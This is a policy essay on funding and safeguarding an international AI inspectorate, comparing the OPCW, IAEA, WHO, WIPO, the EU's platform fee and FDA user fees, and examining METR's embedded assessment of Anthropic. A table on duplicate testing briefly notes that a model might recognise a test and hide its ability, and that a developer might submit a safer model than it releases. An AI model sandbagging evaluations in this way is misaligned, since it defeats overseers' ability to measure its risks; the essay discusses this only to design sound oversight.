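The Convention deals mainly with the second concern. Members approve a list of permitted equipment. The OPCW's secretariat keeps custody of the instruments, calibrates them and protects them against unauthorised changes. It also attaches documents and devices that identify each one as approved. When inspectors arrive in a country, its officials may examine the equipment with the inspectors present and exclude anything that lacks this identification or doesn't match the approved description. Inspectors may also ask to use equipment already at the site. They then don't have to transport their own, but must rely on a machine the inspected party owns.

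These rules might not reveal a fault that a donor built in before delivery. UNSCOM's trouble with borrowed eavesdropping equipment in Iraq shows why that matters. An AI body that accepts, say, 20 donated power meters could choose two at random, take them apart and compare them with the published design. The donor must not know in advance which two the staff will open. The body could then test the other 18 against known loads, seal them and store them itself. This would work for fairly simple devices, but not for the most advanced AI chips.

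### A laboratory built with gifts

By 2017 the OPCW's rented laboratory was ageing and had no room to expand. The OPCW's *Request from the Director-General to States Parties for Voluntary Contributions* (2017) explained that the regular budget had been frozen for several years and that a new building was a one-off cost. It asked members for donations and estimated the cost at €20 million to €25 million.

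The budget for the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology, inaugurated in May 2023, rose to €33.5 million, all from voluntary contributions. The organisation's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology* lists gifts of €34.6 million from 56 member states, the European Union, Israel, several scientific societies and a few individuals. The EU gave the most, €8.1 million. The United States gave $7.0 million and Canada €6.6 million, so these three supplied about three-fifths of the total. China gave $30,000, and Russia is not on the list.

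This is one of the safer ways to use a large gift. The donors can't take the building back if they dislike a finding, and so many countries contributed that it is hard to call the laboratory one government's property. But the 2017 request said the running costs would go into the OPCW's future operating budgets, which members fund mainly through dues. Governments that gave nothing now help pay for the Centre, and its costs have to come out of a frozen budget every year.

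### Credits, software and chips

Donated computing power can be much easier to withdraw than a donated building. Suppose a cloud company in country A offers the example body €25 million a year in credits, as much as its whole computing budget. The body could run twice as many tests. But if members responded by spending their own €25 million on something else, testing would stop whenever the company withdrew the credits.

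A company that donates cloud credits could also learn a lot about the body's inspections. Confidential computing might hide the questions and answers, but the company would still see when a test started and how many chips it used. That information could be valuable if the body was testing a rival's unreleased model. The body should therefore use credits from AI developers, or from cloud companies with a stake in them, only for work that involves no secrets, such as training staff or trying out test methods on published models.

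Donated test software costs little to copy and can save the body months of writing a good test. Even if the body keeps its own questions secret, a developer that supplied the software may have set the scoring so that borderline answers count as safe. The body should insist on getting the source code and check the scoring by hand on a sample of answers. Some test programs use an AI model to grade answers. If that model comes from a company under inspection, the company's product would be used to grade both its own systems and its competitors'.

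Chips that the body owns outright are closer to the OPCW's building. The donor can't easily reclaim them, and the body can keep them disconnected from the internet. The running costs are manageable. If 1,000 chips draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, and electricity costs €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill is about €1.8 million a year. But chips age much faster than buildings, so the body would probably need another gift within five years, perhaps from the same donor. It should save for replacements from the start.

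### One test on two suppliers' machines

The OPCW's method can be adapted to AI. Suppose the example body wants to know whether an unreleased model from country A helps people break into computer networks. It can use donated computing time in a government data centre in country A and in a public computing centre in country C, where the chips are a different make.

The body's staff write 1,000 questions. They run some of them repeatedly on the body's own machines and select 50 on which the model always behaves the same way. The model helps the attacker in 25 of these planted cases, the controls, and refuses in the other 25, the blanks. The staff mix the 50, unmarked, with the other questions and send all 1,000 to both centres.

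Suppose an honest run would produce 200 harmful answers, including the 25 controls. To protect the company, someone at the centre in country A replaces 20 of them with refusals, without knowing which are controls. The chance that at least one of the 20 is a control is about 94%. Comparing the two centres' answers one by one would reveal all 20 differences, but it wouldn't show which centre was wrong. A wrong answer on a control would point to country A, but the staff would need to rerun the disputed questions on their own machines before accusing anyone, because the same model can answer slightly differently on different chips.

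The table shows which failures this arrangement would catch.

| Failure | Would the test catch it? |
|---|---|
| One centre changes answers or has faulty machines | Very probably, because the two sets of answers differ |
| Both centres use scoring software with the same error | Only if the error affects a planted case |
| The two centres agree to change the same answers | Probably, if they change many and don't know the planted cases |
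| All the machines, including the body's own, share a hidden fault | Probably not |
| The model recognises the test and hides its ability | No, because it would do so on every machine |
| The developer submits a safer model than the one it will release | No, because both centres would test the wrong model |
| The questions don't cover the dangerous ability | No |
| A centre copies the questions or the model | No, because the answers would still be correct |

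When a developer deceives the body, the problem resembles the one with the Ukrainian samples because it starts before the evidence reaches a laboratory. To confirm that it has the right model, the body would need to compare the tested version with the released one, which it can do only if the company's access terms allow it. A developer might also object to placing an unreleased model in two data centres, since each copy adds to the risk of theft.

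Finding suitable computing centres would be harder than finding chemistry laboratories, because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. But testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so public centres in other countries could probably do the testing. The body could qualify them the way the OPCW qualifies laboratories, by regularly sending them models with known abilities and suspending centres that report the wrong results.

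Running every test twice would halve the number of tests the body could afford. The body could repeat only a random sample of most tests, but it should fully repeat any test whose result it plans to use in a finding, including a finding that a company has complied. At least one of the two centres should be outside the company's home country, and the body should pay for that centre from dues.

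## Working with AI companies on standards and model access

Running the same test in two data centres works only if the developer hands over the right model, which only the developer has. Companies have a weaker position in the nuclear and chemical fields. Governments built the first reactors and bombs, so when the IAEA opened in 1957 its members could lend it people who knew as much as any company. Chemical manufacturers know their own plants best, but the chemistry of nerve agents is decades old and laboratories in 24 countries can analyse a sample for the OPCW. AI developers, by contrast, employ many of the leading experts, keep their best models on their own machines and hold the only full records of how they trained them. Baker and colleagues point out that most rules on AI raise the same problem of identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that someone can test them.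 Those are also the developer's most valuable secrets.

The chemical industry also had less to lose from oversight than AI companies do. Manufacturers advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and hosted trial inspections, and the main American trade association urged the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. Few of these companies wanted to make weapons, so inspections protected their reputations at a modest cost, whereas an AI inspectorate would examine AI companies' main product.

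### How a standard gets written

A technical standard turns a general duty into something an inspector can check. For example, a rule might require developers to keep the risk of their models helping with cyberattacks "appropriately low". One draft standard could fail a model that gives usable help on more than ten of 1,000 set questions, while another could require the developer to document a process for assessing the risk. Only the first would let an inspector find that a model is dangerous, because the second checks only whether the document exists. A company engineer could move the committee drafting the standard from the first version to the second just by pointing out, perhaps correctly, that ten is an arbitrary number.

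The main international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. One member proposes a standard, and if enough others agree to work on it, they nominate experts to a working group that writes a draft. The national bodies comment on the draft, the group revises it, and each country then casts one vote. A text passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years. The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a company can be certified without any of its models passing a particular safety test.

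Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee started work in 2021. The process is similar, except that larger countries' votes count for more and the European Commission can request a standard to support a law. If the Commission accepts the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law, which gives companies a strong reason to care about the wording. A 2022 EU law reserves the main decisions on requested standards for the national bodies, so companies can't vote on them directly, but their employees can join the national delegations and write the drafts.

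Employers usually pay for their experts' time and travel, and some national bodies also charge for a seat. If an expert costs €200,000 a year to employ, spends a fifth of the year on a committee and makes four trips at €2,000 each, the time and travel cost €48,000 a year, or €144,000 over three years. A large developer could easily afford to send ten people, while a small charity would struggle to send one. The EU pays for some consumer, trade union and environmental groups to take part and gives grants to individual experts, which helps but doesn't close the gap.

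The best available count of who attends the European AI committee comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In January 2025 it looked at the employers of the 143 members it had identified and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM. The count gives someone who never speaks the same weight as the person editing the draft, and it treats all consultants as industry, whoever their clients are. It shows who was in a position to influence the text, but not whether they changed it.

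The work has also run very late. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. By October 2025 the two bodies were aiming for the last quarter of 2026. They agreed to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on texts that had already passed a first one. This saves months but gives more influence to the few people who finish the drafts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law's duties on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay the following May. The postponement gave companies over a year more without the duties, so they had little reason to hurry, though nobody has shown that they stalled the committee on purpose.

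Companies reply that standards written without engineers fail, and they have a point. In October, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, explained that an AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A committee that didn't know this might write a standard for testing the model alone and miss most of what the agent can do. This is a strong argument for including engineers on the committee, but it does little to justify giving their employers more than half the seats.

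### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A good standard is of little use to testers who can't access the model, and so far developers have mostly decided who gets access. The most ambitious example involves METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try those models.

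METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many test scores, progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before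 METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details because they might help rival developers move faster. This is a serious reason. If the evidence showed which research methods were working, publishing it could speed up the race that METR was trying to measure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more broadly that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets outsiders see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. This secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

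METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, had made the general point a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She warns that talk of auditing AI companies is ahead of the science, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. She argues that standards can't develop if the evidence stays private and everyone depends on opaque judgement. If she is right, redactions do lasting damage, because they deprive the committees writing the next standards of the facts they need.

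Others thought the trade-off worthwhile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and urged the US Congress to demand the full version. Unlike a parliament, an international body could do that only if its treaty gave it the power.

There is already some evidence that outside access corrects what a company tells the public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just under a factor of two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Without access, outsiders would not have known how close the public wording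 was to being misleading.

### Is an invited tester independent?

The writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and it is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the acceleration assessment, one team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

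METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and found that its evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. A captured evaluator would probably not have published the criticism.

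The objection about staff seems weaker than the one about authority. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks. If the example body examined five developers in this depth twice a year, it would need about 275 person-weeks, or six specialists working 46 weeks each. It could easily spare six of its 60 specialists, though each assessment would answer only one large question.

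Authority is harder to get. METR has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even without any threat from Anthropic, an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism, as does a tester on loan who will return to her old institute.

Better publication terms don't necessarily let the public see more, either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and Anthropic redacted nothing. But its METR reviewers had seen only a company report, so they had few secrets to reveal. The acceleration team, which saw far more, had to leave out far more. An inspectorate should expect the same trade-off and judge a company's openness by what inspectors can examine as well as what they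 can publish.

### Granted access and legal access

In mid-October, Anthropic announced improved terms for a team of six METR staff, who get company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance and, according to EconoTimes, decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

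Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies. Developers give it free use of their models, however, which is a gift in kind. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who depend on a company financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criterion, but a team working on the company's laptops, in its offices and with its permission is operationally dependent while the job lasts.

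The EU's AI Act offers an alternative by letting the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Question | METR's acceleration assessment | METR's team under the October terms | Evaluation under the EU's AI Act |
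|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | METR, but Anthropic could decline requests | METR, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | The AI Office |
| Who controls publication? | METR, after Anthropic redacted any non-public information it wished | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Who can end access? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company can refuse, but risks a fine |
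| Who pays the testers? | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free use of its models | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | The EU |

Legal powers suit an inspectorate better than voluntary access, because the company can't choose a friendlier tester or end the work when it becomes awkward. But voluntary access can reveal more. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, whereas METR saw data on models that Anthropic had not released. Employees who regard an evaluator as a colleague may also volunteer facts that a lawyer would have told them to withhold from a regulator. The same people can do both kinds of work, since METR also gives the European AI Office technical assistance.

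Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges correctly objects that a bank can't send its examiners away, but legal authority doesn't guarantee independence. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, at its request. He found that its examiners, despite their legal powers, deferred too much to the banks they supervised. An AI body would therefore need to rotate its resident inspectors even if a treaty guaranteed them entry.

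The treaty should let the body choose its own questions and test the surrounding software as well as the model. It should also treat a refusal of access as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what a company was hiding. The body should pay its testers and always publish its conclusion. A company could ask for redactions, but a panel with no stake in the company should decide on them, and a second team should be able to read the full evidence and say whether it agrees. The public still could not check the findings, but they would not depend on one team's judgment alone.

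### How WHO deals with companies and foundations

Of the three older bodies, WHO has the most detailed rules for dealing with private organisations. Its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which members adopted in 2016 after years of argument, covers companies, charities, universities and philanthropic foundations. Before WHO works with an organisation, staff must check who owns and funds it and assess the risk of a conflict of interest. WHO then lists the organisation in a public register.

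The framework bars any engagement with the arms and tobacco industries, or with groups that work to further the tobacco industry's interests. The tobacco ban reflects WHO's own experience. In 2000, a committee led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner examined internal company documents released through lawsuits and found that tobacco companies had spent years trying to undermine WHO's work, including by secretly paying supposedly independent experts. WHO hadn't known the extent of this, and without the lawsuits it might never have found out.

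WHO may accept money from other companies under conditions. It may not normally accept funds for a project from a company with a direct commercial interest in the project's outcome. The rule is sensible for a health agency because a software company has little stake in a malaria programme. At an AI inspectorate, the same rule would exclude nearly every gift from AI developers, because they have a stake in how the inspectorate tests their own models and those of their rivals.

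The framework is more lenient towards foundations, provided they are independent of business. The Gates Foundation tested this condition in January 2017, when WHO's Executive Board admitted it to "official relations", a status that lets an organisation attend and speak at governing meetings but not vote. The Board did so despite campaigners' objections that the foundation's endowment was invested in food and drink companies whose products harm health. By then, WHO received so much money from the foundation that refusing would have been very hard, which is a good reason to settle such rules before accepting any gifts.

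An AI body would face harder cases. The foundation that controls OpenAI also holds a large stake in the company, so the body should treat it as part of the company, whatever its legal form. Copying the ban on the arms industry would also cause problems, because in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A body that refused all contact with military suppliers could not inspect any of these four companies.

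### Private donors to the IAEA

The IAEA gets most of its money from governments, and some of its supporters have wanted it to seek private funding too. World Nuclear News' *IAEA could benefit from non-state funding, says report* describes a working group convened by the Partnership for a Secure America, a Washington nonprofit, with members from 17 countries, including former IAEA officials and ambassadors. The group argued that governments were short of money after the 2008 recession, and that businesses and foundations could help pay for nuclear security and technical cooperation. It suggested that the director general recruit a team of corporate executives to raise funds. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, itself a foundation, paid for the project.

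The group's proposals wisely left inspections alone, but corporate gifts could cause trouble elsewhere. A company that sells reactors might gladly fund training for officials in countries about to buy one. Even excellent training could leave those officials more familiar with that company's designs than with its competitors'.

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that couldn't buy it elsewhere, on condition that member states added $100 million. They did, the IAEA's Board approved the plan in 2010, and the reserve, in Kazakhstan, received its first uranium in 2019. Some developing countries had feared that the reserve would become an excuse to discourage them from enriching uranium themselves. The Board's vote gave them a chance to object, so the donor's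 influence looks legitimate. Still, a private donor with no vote was able to put a project on the agenda of a body whose regular budget was several times larger than the gift.

### Bar, cap or admit?

An AI inspectorate can't test a model it has no access to, so a ban on contact with AI companies would leave it relying on their public statements. The case for a ban is that tobacco companies, with billions at stake, tried to corrupt WHO and hid it well, and that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a set of conditions. WHO, however, can fight smoking without those companies' help.

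A cap would let company engineers take part without dominating, but it would be hard to meet. If the European committee had limited company and consultancy staff to a third of its members, it could have kept only 32 of the 78 alongside its 65 or so other members. To keep all 78, it would have needed 91 more people from universities, public bodies and charities. Companies could also get around a cap by sending consultants or trade associations, and a few well-prepared engineers can still write most of a text.

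Admission under conditions, as at WHO, is the most flexible option and suits companies with knowledge nobody else can supply. Its weakness is that someone has to enforce the conditions, often against a company whose help the body needs at the time. The UN's scientific panel has members employed by AI companies and few published rules on when they must withdraw, so it relies heavily on those members to judge this for themselves.

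An AI body can set different rules for different kinds of company support. It should bar voluntary money from AI developers and the foundations tied to them, because it can get money elsewhere. It could accept compulsory payments, since a company can't withdraw them to punish a finding. For standards, it should combine a cap with conditions. Company engineers could propose wording and explain what is feasible, but they couldn't vote on or edit a text that governs their employer's products, and the body would publish their comments. It should also pay for other experts to attend. At the €48,000 a year assumed earlier, ten experts would cost the example body €480,000, or about 0.5% of its budget.

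## Raising money through fees and levies

An AI oversight body that refuses gifts from developers can still collect money from them through a charge required by treaty or law. Several international bodies and regulators have raised money through such charges, with mixed results.

### Patents and trademarks

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, earns well over 90% of its income by charging fees for international patent and trademark services. An inventor can file one application through WIPO to start the process of seeking patents in more than 150 countries. Before discounts, the basic fee has long been 1,330 Swiss francs, plus 15 francs for each page after the thirtieth. Trademark owners pay at least 653 francs for a similar service. The fees bring in over 400 million francs a year, compared with less than 20 million from members' dues, and WIPO usually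 runs a surplus.

WIPO earns more when companies seek more patents, which gives it a reason to encourage patenting. In 2004 Brazil and Argentina led a group of developing countries that accused WIPO of treating stronger patent protection as a goal in itself, and members adopted a reform programme three years later. The fees may not be the cause of this emphasis, because WIPO's founding treaty already requires it to promote intellectual property.

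Governments may also claim a say in how the fees their companies pay are spent. In 2015 the United States objected to WIPO's use of patent fees to cover the deficit of a separate register of regional product names. The United States had opposed the expansion of that register.

An AI body could charge fees, as WIPO does, if its certificate let a developer release a model in every member country without separate national tests. Companies would willingly pay for the certificate, but the body's income would then depend on how many certificates they wanted.

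### Influenza viruses

Drug companies pay WHO for access to its network of influenza laboratories. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after Indonesia protested about virus samples. Under the framework, makers of influenza vaccines, tests and medicines that use the network together contribute $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Members set the sum at half of what the network then cost to run, and the companies divide the payment under a formula based mainly on their influenza sales.

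WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the contribution had raised $350 million and helped 86 countries. Fifteen full payments would have totaled $420 million, and a gradual start probably explains much of the difference. Companies have also promised goods, including about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

The annual sum has not risen since 2011, while American prices have gone up by more than 40%, so it now buys what less than $20 million bought then. WHO also cannot tax companies, and relies on their needing the viruses. A company that can design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may not need a sample, and can argue that it doesn't use the network. An AI body that charged developers for its tests would have the same problem with any developer that had good tests of its own.

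### Iraqi oil

UNMOVIC, the weapons inspectorate that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them, got its money from the country it inspected. Under UN sanctions, Iraq could legally sell its oil only through a UN-controlled account. The Security Council set aside 0.8% of the revenue for UNMOVIC, according to UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency*. Every $10 billion in oil sales therefore provided $80 million for inspections, and no parliament had to approve the money each year.

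The percentage was not tied to the cost of inspections. At the end of 2004, nearly two years after the inspectors had left Iraq, UNMOVIC's account still held about $345.9 million, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 June 2005 from the Secretary-General* (2005). The Security Council then moved $200 million to a development fund for Iraq and credited part of the rest against Iraq's UN dues. It later used more than $2 million to pay Iraq's arrears to the IAEA.

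UNMOVIC stayed open until June 2007, mainly because the Security Council's members disagreed about how to resolve the question of Iraq's weapons. They would probably have had to decide sooner if its account had been empty. The larger weakness of this model is that it depended on sanctions against a country that had lost a war, so nobody could impose it on the United States or China.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

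The EU charges large technology companies for the cost of supervising them, which makes its fee the most useful model for AI. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year it estimates the cost of this work for the following year and divides it among the services according to how many users each has and how many days each spent under supervision.

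The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) limits each company's total fee to 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit. The other companies pay any shortfall this creates. Suppose supervision costs €20 million and three companies have equal numbers of users, so each would initially owe €6.67 million. The first made a profit of €40 billion, the second €10 billion and the third a loss. The limit reduces the second company's fee to €5 million and the third's to zero, so the first pays the remaining €15 million.

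The fee has raised money reliably. The Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 for its work in 2026, and every company paid by the end of the year, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission therefore had the money when 2026 began, whereas the IAEA often waits months for its dues. The fee has also raised more than the Commission could spend. The Commission had expected to need €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will deduct the surplus from its estimate for 2027.

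The companies have paid on time, but they have also sued. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024. That is about 0.05% of its 2022 profit, so the fee had apparently reached the limit. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Meta complained that companies with many users pay nothing if they make a loss, leaving others to cover their share.

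On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first year's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had attached its method of counting users to the individual bills, when the law required it to adopt the method in a formal regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the method is an essential part of the fee calculation. The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, so they left the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final.

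The ruling did not settle whether the Commission may use other companies' data to estimate how many users a platform has (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). The Commission called the required change "purely formal" but appealed in November. By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about the fee were pending, including new ones from Google, Amazon and the German fashion retailer Zalando. At the end of August, the Commission had still not used its power to set a counting method by regulation, according to *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026).

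An AI body can avoid most of this by writing the counting method into its treaty or an annex that members approve. It should also copy the EU's practice of collecting the money while a dispute continues.

The profit limit is a worse fit for AI. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reported that the Commission brought ChatGPT under the Act as a search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has been losing money, so a limit of 0.05% of profit reduces its fee to zero. If the losses continue, Zalando will help pay for the supervision of ChatGPT while OpenAI pays nothing. An AI levy should have a minimum payment for all developers, profitable or not.

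### How fees can cause capture

Compulsory fees don't always protect a regulator from capture by the companies that pay them. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1990s the agency often took more than two years to approve a new drug, and patients, including many people with AIDS, were dying while they waited. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

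The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, agency officials negotiate new performance targets with the drug industry, and Congress usually accepts most of what they agree on. Companies therefore help decide how the agency measures its own success. The agency can't easily walk away from the talks, because it would have to dismiss many of its reviewers if Congress let the law lapse. Early versions of the law also barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs for harm after approval.

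The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and withdrawals are so rare that the estimate is very imprecise. Congress's audit office had earlier found that withdrawals rose only from 3.1% of approved drugs before the fees began to 3.5% afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

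Defenders of the fees reply that faster review was the purpose, and that slow review also kills people. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If these figures are even roughly right, the fees did far more good than harm. Some of the speed also came from hiring more reviewers, which doesn't require anyone to be lenient.

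This is a good defence of drug-review fees, but it applies less well to an AI inspectorate. Delaying a useful AI model does harm too, but an inspectorate exists to find violations, and a deadline negotiated with the developer gives inspectors a reason to stop looking. Member states should therefore set any deadlines without negotiating with the companies, and the levy should not expire. A developer should also owe the same amount each year however many times it is inspected. Otherwise the body would earn more by inspecting more, and the companies would have a financial reason to demand fewer inspections.

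### Calculating a levy for AI

Suppose the example body's members want AI companies to cover €20 million of its €100 million budget. If those companies have a combined yearly revenue of €100 billion, a levy of 0.02% of revenue would raise that amount. A company with revenue of €30 billion would pay €6 million, and one with €1 billion would pay €200,000.

Members should fix the total the levy raises, adjust it for inflation and let the rate vary. If the companies' revenue rose to €150 billion, a fixed rate of 0.02% would bring in €30 million whether or not the body could use it, as happened with UNMOVIC. With a fixed total, the rate would fall to about 0.013%.

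Besides revenue, members could base a levy on training compute (the number of calculations a company uses to train its models) or on sales of AI chips. The figures for compute and chips in the table are assumptions.

| Base | Charge that raises €20 million | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.02% of €100 billion | Auditors already check it | A developer that sells nothing pays nothing, and a large group can hide AI income among its other businesses |
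| Training compute | €200,000 per 10²⁶ calculations, if companies use 100 times that amount in a year | It follows the activity that needs inspecting | Companies gain by under-reporting what inspectors most need to know |
| Chip sales | 0.01% of €200 billion, or €3 on a €30,000 chip | There are few sellers, and their records would help inspectors find data centres | It charges buyers who never train a model, and misses chips that companies make for themselves |

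A charge of €200,000 is small compared with the cost of a large training run, so few companies would cheat to avoid it. But a company that had under-reported its compute to save money would have to repeat the false figure to the inspectors. Revenue seems the best base for the charge, provided that every developer above a certain level of training compute pays the minimum.

New York has already chosen a similar combination. From 2027, its RAISE Act will make large developers pay a share of the running costs of a new state office that oversees them. The charge applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The charge was a late addition to the bill, and California's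 similar law did not include one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York may not be able to collect the money. DWT warns that the law could be a prime target for the federal government, which wants to limit state regulation of AI. The sharp threshold also means, oddly, that a developer with revenue of $499 million pays nothing. An international levy could instead exempt the first €500 million of every company's revenue, so that payments rise gradually once revenue passes that level.

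### Companies in countries that stay outside

An international body has no tax collectors, so its members would have to write the levy into their own laws. They could fairly easily apply it to companies based in a member state. If the United States or China did not join, members could still charge that country's companies for access to their markets.

The EU already bills the companies that run its designated platforms and search engines, and it didn't need consent from the US or Chinese government to do so. Nearly half of these companies are not American, including Chinese companies such as TikTok and Temu, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

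Suppose €40 billion of the AI companies' €100 billion revenue comes from sales in member states. Members could raise the same €20 million by charging 0.05% on those sales. Each government would collect from the companies that sell in its market, wherever those companies are based. If members applied the levy to chip sales instead, customs offices could collect it on imports.

A company that sells nothing in member states would escape the levy, and probably inspection as well. The home government of a company that does pay might retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a 3% tax on large digital companies, a day before the first payments were due, after the United States broke off trade talks over it. A levy of 0.05% is much smaller and pays for a specific job, but it might still draw a similar threat. Members would be safer if they all introduced the levy on the same day, because a large group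 of countries is harder to threaten than one.

If governments collected the levy, they could withhold it, as some do with their dues. The treaty should therefore make companies pay directly into the body's account, and leave national courts to pursue those that don't. The EU charges interest on late payments at 3.5 percentage points above a European Central Bank rate, which removes any gain from delay.

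### Money for poorer countries

The best-known international proposals for AI funding are about helping countries use AI. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025) sets out several options. The main one is a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, for countries that have almost no computing power, data or trained staff of their own. A UN advisory body had recommended such a fund in 2024.

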